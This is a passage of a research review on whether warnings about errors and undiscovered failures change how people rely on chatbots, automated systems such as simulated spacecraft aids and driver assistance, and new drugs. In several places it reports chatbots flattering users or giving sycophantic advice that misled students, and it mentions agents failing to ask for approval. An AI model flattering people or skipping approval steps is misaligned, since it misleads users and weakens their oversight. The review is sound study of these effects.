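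Links to sources offer some protection against undiscovered failures that produce false statements. A user who follows a good link can spot a wrong fee even if nobody knew the chatbot got fees wrong.

### People who always check and people who never do

Yazan and colleagues made checking even easier by putting a web search button below the chatbot. They recorded which pages people visited with a browser extension participants had agreed to install. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Only 54, about a quarter, did so for some questions but not others.

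People checked about as often when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Their general trust in chatbots predicted much better whether they would check. This suggests that a general reminder would help a limited number of people, because those who always check do not need it and those who never check have probably seen similar reminders before. But Yazan and colleagues did not test a warning. Many people also abandoned the study rather than install the extension, so the shares who always or never check may differ among ordinary users.

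Checking did not guarantee a right answer either. People who visited more non-AI websites were no more accurate, possibly because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used those tools more. The advantage may therefore reflect the kind of person who consults them.

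The experiment also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version, after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Warmth had no clear effect on whether they checked. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust it. A developer could therefore undermine a disclaimer by making the chatbot friendlier, without users noticing.

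### Why warnings may do so little

One explanation is habituation, in which people stop noticing a message that is always there. Research on physical warnings supports this, but none of these chatbot experiments measured it. Participants in Bo, Wan and Anderson's study typically finished in about ten minutes and answered only four questions, whereas a regular ChatGPT user sees the same line every day.

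The results loosely fit habituation. Kiyak and colleagues used ChatGPT's familiar wording and found no effect, while the two reminders with more encouraging results used new wording inside the chatbot's replies. But the medical students were also unusually sceptical of ChatGPT, which could explain the difference equally well. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow new users for months and see whether a warning that works at first stops working. Bo, Wan and Anderson suggest varying a disclaimer's wording, or showing it only where errors are especially likely, to make its effect last longer.

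Warnings may also fail because people do not know how to act on them. The sycophancy labels described a problem without suggesting a response, such as asking the chatbot to argue the other person's side. In the logic experiment, the reminder told people to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could only think again. The experiment may underestimate how much the same reminder would help somebody who can quickly check the marketplace's fee page.

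A third possibility is that people believe a warning but think it applies to others, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a user might accept that chatbots flatter people but doubt that flattery could sway their own judgement, though they did not test this explanation. They also propose that flattery works through feelings that a factual label does not affect, which would fit their finding that people felt just as understood with the label as without it. Earlier research on flattery between people found that it can work even when the recipient recognises it as insincere.

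Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not be enough to protect even experts from its mistakes. NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT while diagnosing fictitious patients, and they did worse when the researchers had planted errors in its suggestions. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

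### The case for small effects

Defenders of warnings can reply that a small effect matters when hundreds of millions of people use a product. Suppose 500 million people each get one answer a week that they could act on, and 1 per cent of these answers are wrong. If a disclaimer stopped 1 in 100 people who would otherwise have acted on a wrong answer, it would prevent up to 50,000 mistakes a week and cost the developer almost nothing. An experiment with a few hundred participants would be very unlikely to detect an effect that small.

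The harm done by a disclaimer grows with scale too. If the disclaimer also led 1 in 100 people to reject a good answer, users would lose up to 4.95 million good answers a week. The disclaimer would be worthwhile only if each mistake did about 99 times as much harm as a good answer did good. That is plausible for advice about chest pain, but not for restaurant recommendations. The argument from scale is therefore much stronger for warnings that help people tell good answers from bad ones.

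Defenders of warnings can argue more convincingly that a ten-minute experiment cannot detect the effect of years of disclaimers. Most people in both groups have probably seen many warnings already, so the studies measure only the effect of one more. Most people in Kelley and colleagues' survey knew that AI makes mistakes, and years of disclaimers may have helped to teach them this.

The experiments also simplify how people use chatbots. According to *Verification Without Distrust*, older reliance studies usually ask people to accept or reject a single recommendation, whereas chatbot users can rephrase a question, ask for reasons or compare several replies. A warning might encourage these habits, but a multiple-choice test would not detect the change.

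The models in the experiments are also old now. Even Ibrahim and colleagues' 2026 study used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. People's reactions probably change more slowly than the models do, but errors have become rarer. When Yazan and colleagues looked for questions that chatbots got wrong, newer models could answer most of those in an existing collection, so they wrote five of their six questions themselves. In many of these experiments, the AI was wrong about half the time. A current chatbot makes far fewer mistakes on ordinary questions, so its users have less reason to stay alert, and any warning that makes them reject answers indiscriminately will make them reject more correct ones.

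### Warnings about failures nobody knows

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers knew what would go wrong. They planted false answers or instructed a model to flatter, then measured whether a warning helped. A study by Bean and others, which Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, let a chatbot's medical errors arise naturally but did not test a warning. None of these experiments set out to test a warning about failures the developer didn't know about, and no such study of a chatbot appears to exist.

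The database course came closest to testing a warning about an undiscovered failure, though only by accident. Bo, Kumar and colleagues had not intended the tutor to mislead students. They later attributed its poor advice partly to sycophancy, because students asked, for example, whether a particular option was correct when the right answer might have been "None of these". The researchers had written the reminder before they knew about this problem, and students who saw the reminder lost about a third as many marks as those who did not.

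This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one question in one course and could be due to chance. Sycophancy was also a known failure mode by then, even though the researchers had not expected it to affect this question. The general advice to verify happened to suit this failure because students could compare the tutor's claims with their lecture notes.

A developer could run a much better test by showing different warnings to randomly chosen groups of users when it launches a model, and recording what each group does. Once somebody discovers a failure that was unknown at launch, the developer could check whether any of the warnings had made people less likely to act on it. Until a company does this and publishes the results, the closest evidence comes from other fields, including experiments with drivers and operators of automated systems and a randomised trial of a warning that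 a drug is new.

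## What happens when operators are told that an automated system may fail?

Psychologists have studied what goes wrong when pilots, drivers and plant operators rely too much on imperfect machines. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its limits require. *Automation bias* is the tendency to let the system's output replace one's own judgement, which leads people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem because no alarm sounded.

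Researchers have tested in several experiments whether warnings help. In some, participants also faced failures that nobody had described to them or let them practise handling. Those cases come closest to an undiscovered failure mode.

### Hearing about failures and seeing them

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in Berlin in which 24 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its output by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but they had two other tasks to do at the same time.

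The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. Half the students then practised with an aid that worked perfectly. The other half practised with an aid that missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they knew about the misses.

In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen failures during practice. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, only 22 per cent of the first group overlooked it, so experiencing one real failure seems to have prepared them better than the warning did.

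The aid then failed in a different way, raising the alarm but giving a false diagnosis. Across both groups, 74 per cent of students followed that diagnosis, and those who had seen failures in practice did no better than the rest. They had learned to watch for missing alarms but not to question a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missing alarms.

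The researchers see some good in this, because it means people can distrust one part of a system without rejecting all of it. But the finding is discouraging where failures are still undiscovered, because experiencing one kind of failure protected people only from that kind. The spoken warning was broad enough to cover both kinds, but most students who had only heard it overlooked the first missing alarm, and about three-quarters accepted the false diagnosis.

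Each group had only about a dozen students. Every student received the warning, so the experiment measures what experience adds to a warning but does not measure the effect of the warning itself.

### The first failure

People tend to handle the first failure of a reliable system worse than later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested this on 88 students with a newer version of the same simulation. They told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses. The aid gave half the students a false diagnosis at the start of the session, and it gave all of them one at the end, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses.

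Of the 44 students who had not seen a false diagnosis before the final one, 9 followed it, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. How long the system had been reliable made no significant difference. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, 6 of 22 followed the false diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did after 20. This suggests that whether people follow a false diagnosis depends on whether they have ever seen the system fail, although 20 correct diagnoses over two hours is a short record compared with months of daily use.

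Time does seem to matter when people monitor automation. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), people monitored a flight simulation in which the automation failed only once. More of them noticed the failure if it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. But people with no other tasks in the simulation noticed it equally often in both periods.

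Students in the Berlin experiment lost trust sharply after a failure and regained it slowly. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, likewise found that failures affect people's behaviour more strongly than reliable performance does. One early error can therefore make a user more careful for some time, a benefit that users who never encounter an error will miss.

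People can check an automated system's answer and still miss its error. Of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed to expose it. Four of those 5 seem to have looked at the readings with little or no awareness of what they showed, which Reichenbach and colleagues compare to looking without seeing. A reminder to check may get someone to open a source but not to compare it properly with the system's answer.

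First failures also go badly because the operator needs more skill than average to handle them. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, pointed out that when a person has to take over from automation, something has probably already gone wrong and may need an unusual response. Many chatbot users are in a similar position, because they ask about subjects they know too little about to judge the answer.

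People sometimes keep relying on a system even after seeing it fail. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes how operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. The operators had noticed that some of the displays were wrong, but still acted on the system's classification of the aircraft as threats.

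### Three descriptions of the same car

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to maintain a distance from the vehicle in front. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver must sometimes take over. Beggiato's *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* describes an experiment in which 51 people used identical systems to drive the same 56-kilometre stretch of simulated motorway three times in six weeks. One group read a correct description of the system. Another read an idealised version that left out its problems, and a third read about the real problems plus some that never occurred.

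Trust grew steadily among drivers with the correct description, even though they experienced the problems. Drivers with the idealised description lost trust throughout. Drivers who had been warned about too many problems trusted the system less at first, but their trust then grew in the same way as the correctly informed group's. On this evidence, listing a few hazards too many lowers users' trust only temporarily.

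The drivers also had a visual side task, and the researchers measured how alert they were to the road by how much of the task they did. Correctly informed drivers did less of the side task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description cut back only after a problem had surprised them once, and then did so in similar situations. The correct description helped with the problems it named, but drivers had no protection the first time they met a problem nobody had described to them. Nobody received a general warning that other, unknown problems might exist, so the experiment does not show whether one would have helped.

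By the second drive, drivers were already less alert to problems they had been warned about but had not encountered. In a study on real roads, 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove one route ten times in two months. They also tended to forget the system limits they never encountered. Beggiato therefore recommends periodic reminders.

### Why a true warning comes to look false

A warning about an undiscovered failure is likely to fade in the same way, because most users will not encounter the failure for a long time. The more reliable the system, the longer they will go without encountering it. The table shows how many users would have seen no error after 100 or 1,000 uses, assuming errors are independent and users notice them all. The last column shows how much time someone would spend per error found if they checked every answer and each check took two minutes.

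| Error rate | No error in 100 uses | No error in 1,000 uses | Checking time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% of users | Almost none | 40 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Almost none | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 33 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 333 hours |

Suppose the lamp seller takes "can make mistakes" to mean that the chatbot gets about 1 answer in 50 wrong. At that rate, she would have less than a 2 per cent chance of getting 200 right answers in a row, so after such a run she can reasonably conclude that the warning is exaggerated. But if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a run is 82 per cent. Her experience is therefore strong evidence that errors are not frequent, but almost no evidence against rare ones. The notice under the chat box does not indicate how often to expect errors.

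The developer, by contrast, sees failures across all users. If a million people each ask 200 questions and 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong, users will receive about 200,000 wrong answers, but about 819,000 of the people will receive none. The developer knows that the warning is true, even though most users' own experience seems to contradict it. Slides from a 2021 workshop at the US National Academies make the same point with a "black swan", a failure that affects 0.1 per cent of the population but never the typical user.

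Someone who stops checking at this point may be acting sensibly. The lamp seller would have to spend 33 hours checking to avoid one wrong fee, far more time than most fees are worth. She may also be better off never checking the reliable chatbot than checking a less reliable one. If a chatbot gets 1 answer in 20 wrong and she catches half the errors, she will act on 25 wrong answers in every 1,000, compared with one if the error rate is 1 in 1,000 and she checks nothing.

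This reasoning is wrong if the remaining failures are much more harmful than the ones the developer has fixed. In the example, the one remaining error would have to do more than 25 times as much harm as an earlier one. Nobody knows how harmful an undiscovered failure will be, so the user can't tell whether her good record is a reason to stop checking.

### Eyes on the road

Reminders can prevent the fading that Beggiato describes, but they may keep people watching without making them ready to act. Victor and colleagues (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018) had 106 drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car in three test-track experiments. After 30 minutes without a problem, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed either a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the driver's path.

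Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also explicitly told them about the system's limits and their own responsibilities. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act. Half an hour of smooth driving had apparently led them to expect that the car would deal with it.

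The instructions may still have done some good. Most of these drivers did not crash in this way, and we can't tell from the 28 per cent figure how many would have crashed without instructions. But the researchers knew what kind of event they were preparing drivers for, which a developer warning about an unknown failure would not know.

Teaching drivers the limits of their cars' assistance systems has other drawbacks. Modern cars come with several of these systems, which together have too many limits for most drivers to learn and remember. A survey in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) looked at drivers who already had such systems. It found no significant difference in trust or intended reliance between those who knew more about the limits and those who knew less.

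*Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022) compared two training videos about driver assistance systems. One taught the systems' limits, and the other stressed that the driver remains responsible and must stay engaged. After watching one of the videos, 61 people saw dashcam clips and decided whether they would take control. Both videos lowered trust in situations where the systems might not work, and neither improved people's knowledge or decisions more than the other. But the video about limits also lowered trust in situations that the systems could handle. Its viewers became more cautious without becoming better at telling when caution was necessary.

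A later simulator experiment, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), bears more directly on undiscovered failures, because some events had appeared in the training and others had not. With no hazard in sight, drivers who had learned about their responsibility took fewer glances of three seconds or longer at a side task than drivers who had learned about limits or had no training. They also took control sooner than the drivers who had learned about limits, but so did the untrained drivers.

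Being attentive before anything goes wrong should help with any sudden hazard, including one that no trainer has thought of. General advice improved drivers' attention, but DeGuzman and Donmez found that knowing what to look for gave them a further advantage in events that the training had covered. In those events, for example, drivers with responsibility training spent more of their time looking at the cues that something was about to happen.

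### A warning about when to expect failure

The best evidence that warnings help comes from simulated air traffic control. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) gave people an automated aid that found and resolved conflicts between aircraft. It failed only once, so nobody could learn from earlier errors. The researchers told people to expect high or low reliability, either throughout the task or at particular times. People detected the failure better when it came at a time they expected the aid to be less reliable.

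This shows that words alone can help people catch a first failure. The instructions told people when to be more careful and did not have to identify the conflict that the aid would miss. Google Cloud similarly warns customers in its documentation that Gemini is weaker in unusual situations. A developer could give such a warning about failures nobody has found if it had good evidence about where they were likely to occur.

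However, the researchers knew when the aid would fail and arranged the instructions accordingly. A developer that guesses wrong about when a system will fail could make people less careful when it does. The aid also failed at the job people were supervising, so the experiment does not show that the benefit would extend to a different kind of failure.

### When an explanation increases reliance

Explaining in advance why a system might fail can make people rely on it more. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked students to search photographs for a camouflaged soldier with an automated aid. The students at first assumed the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable version, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

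This result resembles the one for cruise control, where correctly informed drivers kept their trust when problems occurred. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) also found that drivers temporarily lost trust in an automated car after a malfunction, but not if they had received information beforehand. Customers seem to forgive failures they expected, so companies have a commercial reason to be frank about the limits they know of.

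That is good for users if the system is reliable and they would otherwise have abandoned it. But an explanation can make people think they understand a system's errors better than they do. Someone who learns that a chatbot invents citations may conclude that its other answers are safe. None of these experiments tested whether hearing about one failure makes people less alert to other kinds. A developer that publishes a long list of known limits would need to know this, because readers might assume the list is complete.

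### Evidence from real roads and from AI

Professionals and ordinary drivers show the same weaknesses outside these experiments. DeGuzman notes that over-reliance on driver assistance systems has contributed to several fatal collisions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, uses Tesla's cars as a case study of how drivers' knowledge and trust affect the way they supervise automation. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with users of Tesla's driving systems. One driver recalls that the system switched itself off because "I was just not paying attention". Another forgot to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone.

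These accounts show that people can grow complacent in a car that monitors them and beeps when they stop paying attention, but not how often this happens or whether warnings reduce it. Simulators give a better comparison. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded to hazards significantly later when they supervised a car that controlled its own speed and steering than when they drove it themselves.

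Reviews of the research differ in emphasis on how much training can achieve. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This seems right if "prevented" means eliminated, since some students in Berlin still followed a false diagnosis after experiencing a failure. But the share who did so fell from 20 to under 5 per cent, so the right kind of experience can greatly reduce the problem.

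In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 newer studies of people working with AI, with 19,774 participants. They found that explaining an AI system's output may make it more acceptable to users but often does not improve their decisions. Very technical or very simple explanations can even reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Putting more effort into verification made people less likely to accept wrong recommendations, so Romeo and Conti favour designs that get people to check recommendations for themselves.

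### How far this applies to chatbots and agents

Findings about slow reactions and wandering attention matter less for chatbots than for driving, because a driver may have a second or two to react, while someone reading a chatbot's answer can usually take as long as they like. The false diagnoses in the spacecraft simulation are a closer match to chatbot use, because the students had a plausible recommendation and the means to check it.

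Chatbot users are probably also worse off than the people in these experiments, because they may act on a wrong answer and never find out. A driver can see that the car has failed to brake, and in Berlin the experimenter told students about the faults they had missed during practice. A chatbot user who misses an error counts the answer as correct, so experience increases trust when it should reduce it.

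A chatbot also has far more ways to fail than the spacecraft aid, which had two main functions. Experience of failure in one function did not carry over to the other. If the same is true of chatbots, someone who catches one inventing a citation will check its citations more carefully but not its arithmetic or its medical advice. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every automated function. A developer could train new users on the failures it knows about, perhaps by showing them some convincing wrong answers, but it cannot demonstrate a failure that nobody has found.

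Experience with a chatbot also goes out of date. The cruise control in Beggiato's experiment was the same on all three drives, but developers often change a chatbot's underlying model while keeping its name. A user who has learned where the old version fails may keep checking for those failures after an update and miss new ones.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are more like the systems in the control-room experiments. Someone who leaves an agent to work for an hour has to notice when it goes wrong, often while doing something else. GPT-6 Astra is meant to ask for approval before certain actions, and these requests work rather like alarms. A user who has seen the agent ask permission for something foolish may read later requests more carefully. If the Berlin results carry over, that experience will not make the user more likely to notice when the agent fails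 to ask.

Some people may respond to such risks by using a second AI system to check the first. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (2025), another study of simulated air traffic control, suggests that using a simpler aid alongside a more automated one could help people if only the more automated aid failed, but could make things worse if both did. Two chatbots that learned from similar text may share a failure mode that neither developer has found, and a user who saw them agree would have even less reason to look further.

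## How are patients and doctors warned of side effects not yet found?

Drug regulators approve medicines knowing that some will turn out to have serious side effects nobody has found yet. Regulators and researchers have tried warning people of this with a symbol or a plain sentence, and have studied how people respond. These warnings are closer than any chatbot experiment to what an AI developer would have to write about an undiscovered failure, because the people who wrote them did not know what the harm would be.

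### Why trials miss side effects

Most of the main trials behind US drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress (2017). The UK's medicines regulator explains in *The Black Triangle Scheme* (MHRA, 2009) that trials like these will identify only the more common side effects. Rare or slow-developing side effects emerge only after many people have taken the medicine.

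Drug trials can miss rare side effects, just as tests can miss rare chatbot failures. A drug that causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000 will probably cause no cases in a trial of 1,000 people, but about 200 if two million people take it after approval. A larger trial would be more likely to reveal this side effect, but a six-month trial of any size would miss one that begins after two years of treatment.

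Some side effects are hard to spot because they resemble common illnesses. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients would have a heart attack in a given year anyway, and a drug raises that to 15. In a year-long trial with 500 people on the drug and 500 on a placebo, there would be about seven or eight heart attacks in the drug group and five in the placebo group. A difference that small could easily be chance, yet if a million patients took the drug, it would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year.

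### How often new dangers emerge

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted three kinds of safety event after approval: withdrawals for safety reasons, official safety notices and new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. By February 2017, 71 of the drugs (32 per cent) had had at least one event. The first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals, so in most cases doctors could keep prescribing the drug with a new warning.

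In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues extended the count to the 560 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. Over a median of 12.1 years, 23 per cent had an event. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that drugs have become safer, because the two groups overlap and many of the newer drugs have had less time for problems to emerge.

Comparing only the first five years after approval is fairer. In that period, 20.7 per cent of drugs approved before March 2008 had an event, compared with 14.4 per cent of those approved later, after a new law had given the FDA more power to monitor drugs. This fall could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Among the drugs that did have an event in their first five years, the median time to the event fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

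Regulators can use figures like these to give patients accurate, useful information about harm that nobody has identified. They could tell patients that roughly a quarter to a third of new drugs have later needed a serious new warning or left the market. Patients would then know how much to trust a new drug's approval, though not which side effects to look out for.

The rate also varies between drugs in ways that regulators can see at approval. After allowing for other differences, Downing and colleagues found that events were nearly four times as frequent among psychiatric drugs as among others. Events were about twice as frequent among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline for a decision, and among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on preliminary evidence to speed access to treatments for serious diseases. A warning based on these differences could be stronger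 for some drugs than for others, which would help patients and doctors choose between them.

Accelerated approval is especially common for cancer drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that received it from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took safety action on 69 per cent of them, after a median of 2.2 years. This count is broader than the other two because it includes ordinary additions to the warnings section of a label, which made up most of the actions. Six of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

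All these figures depend partly on how hard people look for side effects. Mooghali and colleagues found later safety actions for 12 of the 13 drugs whose approval required further studies with safety analyses, and for 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for these analyses where it already suspected problems, or the extra studies may have found problems that would otherwise have been missed.

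Doernberg and colleagues found that safety actions came much later for drugs that treat rare diseases. Their explanation, reported in AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, is that problems are hard to detect when few people take a drug. A clean record may therefore mean that a drug is safe, or only that hardly anyone has used it. Relatedly, Downing told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that the analysis could not show whether regulators were finding the "right number" of problems.

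### What the FDA could have said about Tysabri

In 2004 the FDA approved Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis. *FDA and the Media* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2015) traces what the agency and the press told the public about the drug over the next eight years.

The FDA gave Tysabri accelerated approval after the first year of two-year trials. Its press release called it "exciting news for patients with this serious disease" and listed 15 possible side effects. Within months, two patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection that is often fatal and has no treatment. One of them died, and Tysabri left the market.

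In a new press release, the FDA said that it had looked intensively for possible harm from the drug's effects on the immune system, and that no cases of PML had appeared in the trials. It added that, with any approved therapy, "new and unexpected adverse events may occur". Schwartz and Woloshin argue that the agency should have included a statement like this when it approved the drug, since it was just as true then. The list of 15 side effects may even have led people to think that the FDA already knew what could go wrong.

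That sentence alone would not have helped a patient choose between Tysabri and an older drug, though, because it applies to every medicine. The FDA could have been more specific without knowing anything about PML. It had one year of results, although it had required two for every earlier multiple sclerosis drug, and it knew enough about how Tysabri worked to look for immune problems in particular. It could have told doctors that the drug might cause infections the trials had been too short or too small to reveal. Such a warning is easier to write in hindsight, but the FDA would only have had to name the kind of harm it was already looking for.

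The newspapers conveyed little of this uncertainty. Major newspapers ran only eight stories about the approval. Four presented accelerated approval as a sign of extra promise, and one as a sign of extra uncertainty.

The FDA allowed Tysabri back on the market in 2006 under a programme that restricted who could prescribe it and required careful monitoring. At a public hearing beforehand, many patients had said the drug helped them. The manufacturers put the risk of PML at about 1 in 1,000, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000. At that risk, a trial with 1,000 people on the drug would have had a 37 per cent chance of producing no cases. A one-year trial would have been even more likely to miss PML, because the risk rises after two years of treatment, as researchers later found.

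In 2011 the FDA put the first figures for the risk of PML on the label. The next year it approved a blood test that made them far more precise by detecting antibodies to a common virus. Over four to six years of treatment, about 1.3 per cent of patients with the antibodies would develop PML if they had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, compared with 0.6 per cent if they had not. For patients without the antibodies, the figure was below 0.1 per cent.

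By then, a doctor could tell some patients that their risk of PML was more than ten times that of others. No warning in 2004 could have included this, because researchers needed cases of PML to find out who was at risk. Far fewer people will have heard about the later findings than about the original danger, since the withdrawal generated 292 news stories, the new label 16 and the blood test 21.

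In 2014, ten years after approving Tysabri, the FDA gave accelerated approval to eight drugs. Schwartz and Woloshin found that its press releases for them used almost the same wording as in 2004, and that none highlighted the extra uncertainty that comes with accelerated approval. *New cancer drug approvals* (Cherla, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) found that the FDA told clinicians about fewer than half of the important uncertainties in the trials of cancer drugs it approved from 2019 to 2022.

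When patients and doctors are not told what is unknown about a drug, they cannot tell whether researchers looked for a harm and did not find it, or whether nobody looked. Prescrire's *New drugs* quotes the 2021 head of research and innovation at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), who told a conference that year that people who are not informed about an unknown cannot tell whether it "has ever been looked at".

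### One sentence about a new drug

Schwartz and Woloshin had already tested whether a short explanation would change people's choices. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* summarises the randomised trial they published in 2011. The 2,944 participants came from a research panel of about 30,000 US households. Each chose between two equally effective heartburn drugs with the same known side effects. The FDA had approved one that year and the other eight years earlier.

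One group learned only each drug's FDA approval date. A second group also read that, "as with all new drugs, rare but serious drug side effects may emerge" once more people have used the drug. A third group read this explanation plus advice to ask for a drug with a longer track record.

In the first group, 34 per cent chose the older drug, compared with 53 per cent in each of the other two. The explanation therefore raised the share by 19 percentage points (margin of error 13 to 24), and adding advice made no difference.

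The participants also chose between two cholesterol drugs, after a separate random assignment. One had reduced heart attacks, while the other had only lowered cholesterol. Among people given no explanation, 59 per cent chose the drug that reduced heart attacks. Among those who read that lowering cholesterol does not always lead to better health, 71 per cent chose it, whether or not they also received advice.

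The heartburn sentence is a warning about undiscovered harm in the strict sense, because it names no side effect and nobody could have named one. It is also general, equally true of every new drug, yet it had a larger effect than any of the general disclaimers in the chatbot experiments.

One reason is that the warning applied to only one of the two drugs, so it gave people grounds to prefer the other. The advice added nothing, probably because people could also see the alternative and, once they knew that new drugs carry an extra risk, could work out for themselves that they should choose the older one.

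The choice was also unusually easy because the older drug was just as good in every other way. Even a slight worry about the new one was enough reason to avoid it. Real patients may have to weigh an unknown risk against better relief, a lower price or a doctor's recommendation. Even in this simple case, 47 per cent of people who read the explanation chose the new drug. Some may have assumed that newer drugs are better, which Schwartz and Woloshin describe as a common misconception.

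Many people probably learned something from the sentence. In the same study, 39 per cent of participants believed that the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs, and 25 per cent believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

### When the alternative is worse

Patients with advanced cancer may have no equally good older drug to choose. *Communication of information about new cancer drugs*, Cherla's report to the London School of Economics' US Centre, which funded the research, describes an experiment with 1,105 US adults in May 2025. Participants read about a 38-year-old woman with lung cancer who had already tried two treatments. Only 10 per cent of people in her situation were still alive after five years. Her doctor told her about a newly approved drug, Zenova, which Cherla based on a real one.

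Participants read about the drug's main benefits and risks and rated how likely they would be to take it in her place. They then read one of five statements about gaps in the evidence and rated this again. The share who would probably take the drug fell from 67 to 57 per cent overall. The table shows the fall for each statement.

| What participants learned | Fall in the share willing to take the drug |
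|---|---|
| The drug has only been shown to shrink tumours, not to help patients feel better or live longer | 14.6 points |
| Nobody knows whether patients will notice an improvement | 12.0 points |
| Researchers have not studied the drug in patients of the woman's race and ethnicity | 9.5 points |
| Researchers have not compared the drug with other treatments | 9.1 points |
| Researchers followed patients for only a short time, so longer-term benefits and harms are unknown | 5.1 points |

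The last statement is the closest to a warning about undiscovered side effects, and it had the smallest effect, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The margins of error are wide, so the ranking is uncertain too. A weak response would make sense, though, because a woman who will probably die within five years has little reason to refuse a drug over what it might do to her in ten. An unknown side effect could harm the heartburn patients much more, and they would lose nothing by avoiding that risk.

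People became less willing to take the drug, but the share who felt certain that it would work well fell only from 37 to 35 per cent. Even so, 91 per cent of participants thought that patients should always hear about uncertainties in a drug's benefits and harms.

This experiment has a weakness that the heartburn trial did not. No group answered twice without reading a statement, so some people may have changed their answer only because the researcher told them there was more to know and asked again. Two later studies should address this. Tundra Space's *Communicating Multiple Uncertainties Associated With the Benefits and Risks* describes a July 2025 study of 3,184 adults that compared one or more statements with a control group. The other study, *Uncertainty About the Benefits of New Cancer Drugs and Patients' Treatment Preferences*, involves people who have or have had cancer and was due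 to finish in October 2026. Neither appears to have published results yet.

Other research suggests that people can fail to understand a statement about weak evidence. Craven (2026), in *Study*, reports on a survey of cancer survivors about a proposed scheme that would let the FDA approve some drugs conditionally, on less evidence than usual. Participants read a sample disclaimer, but most seemed unaware that such drugs would have to meet a lower standard. Interviews with US cancer patients in *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* help to explain this. Almost all knew that the FDA approves new cancer drugs, but few knew of the different routes to approval. Some took approval to mean that a drug was better than the standard treatment.

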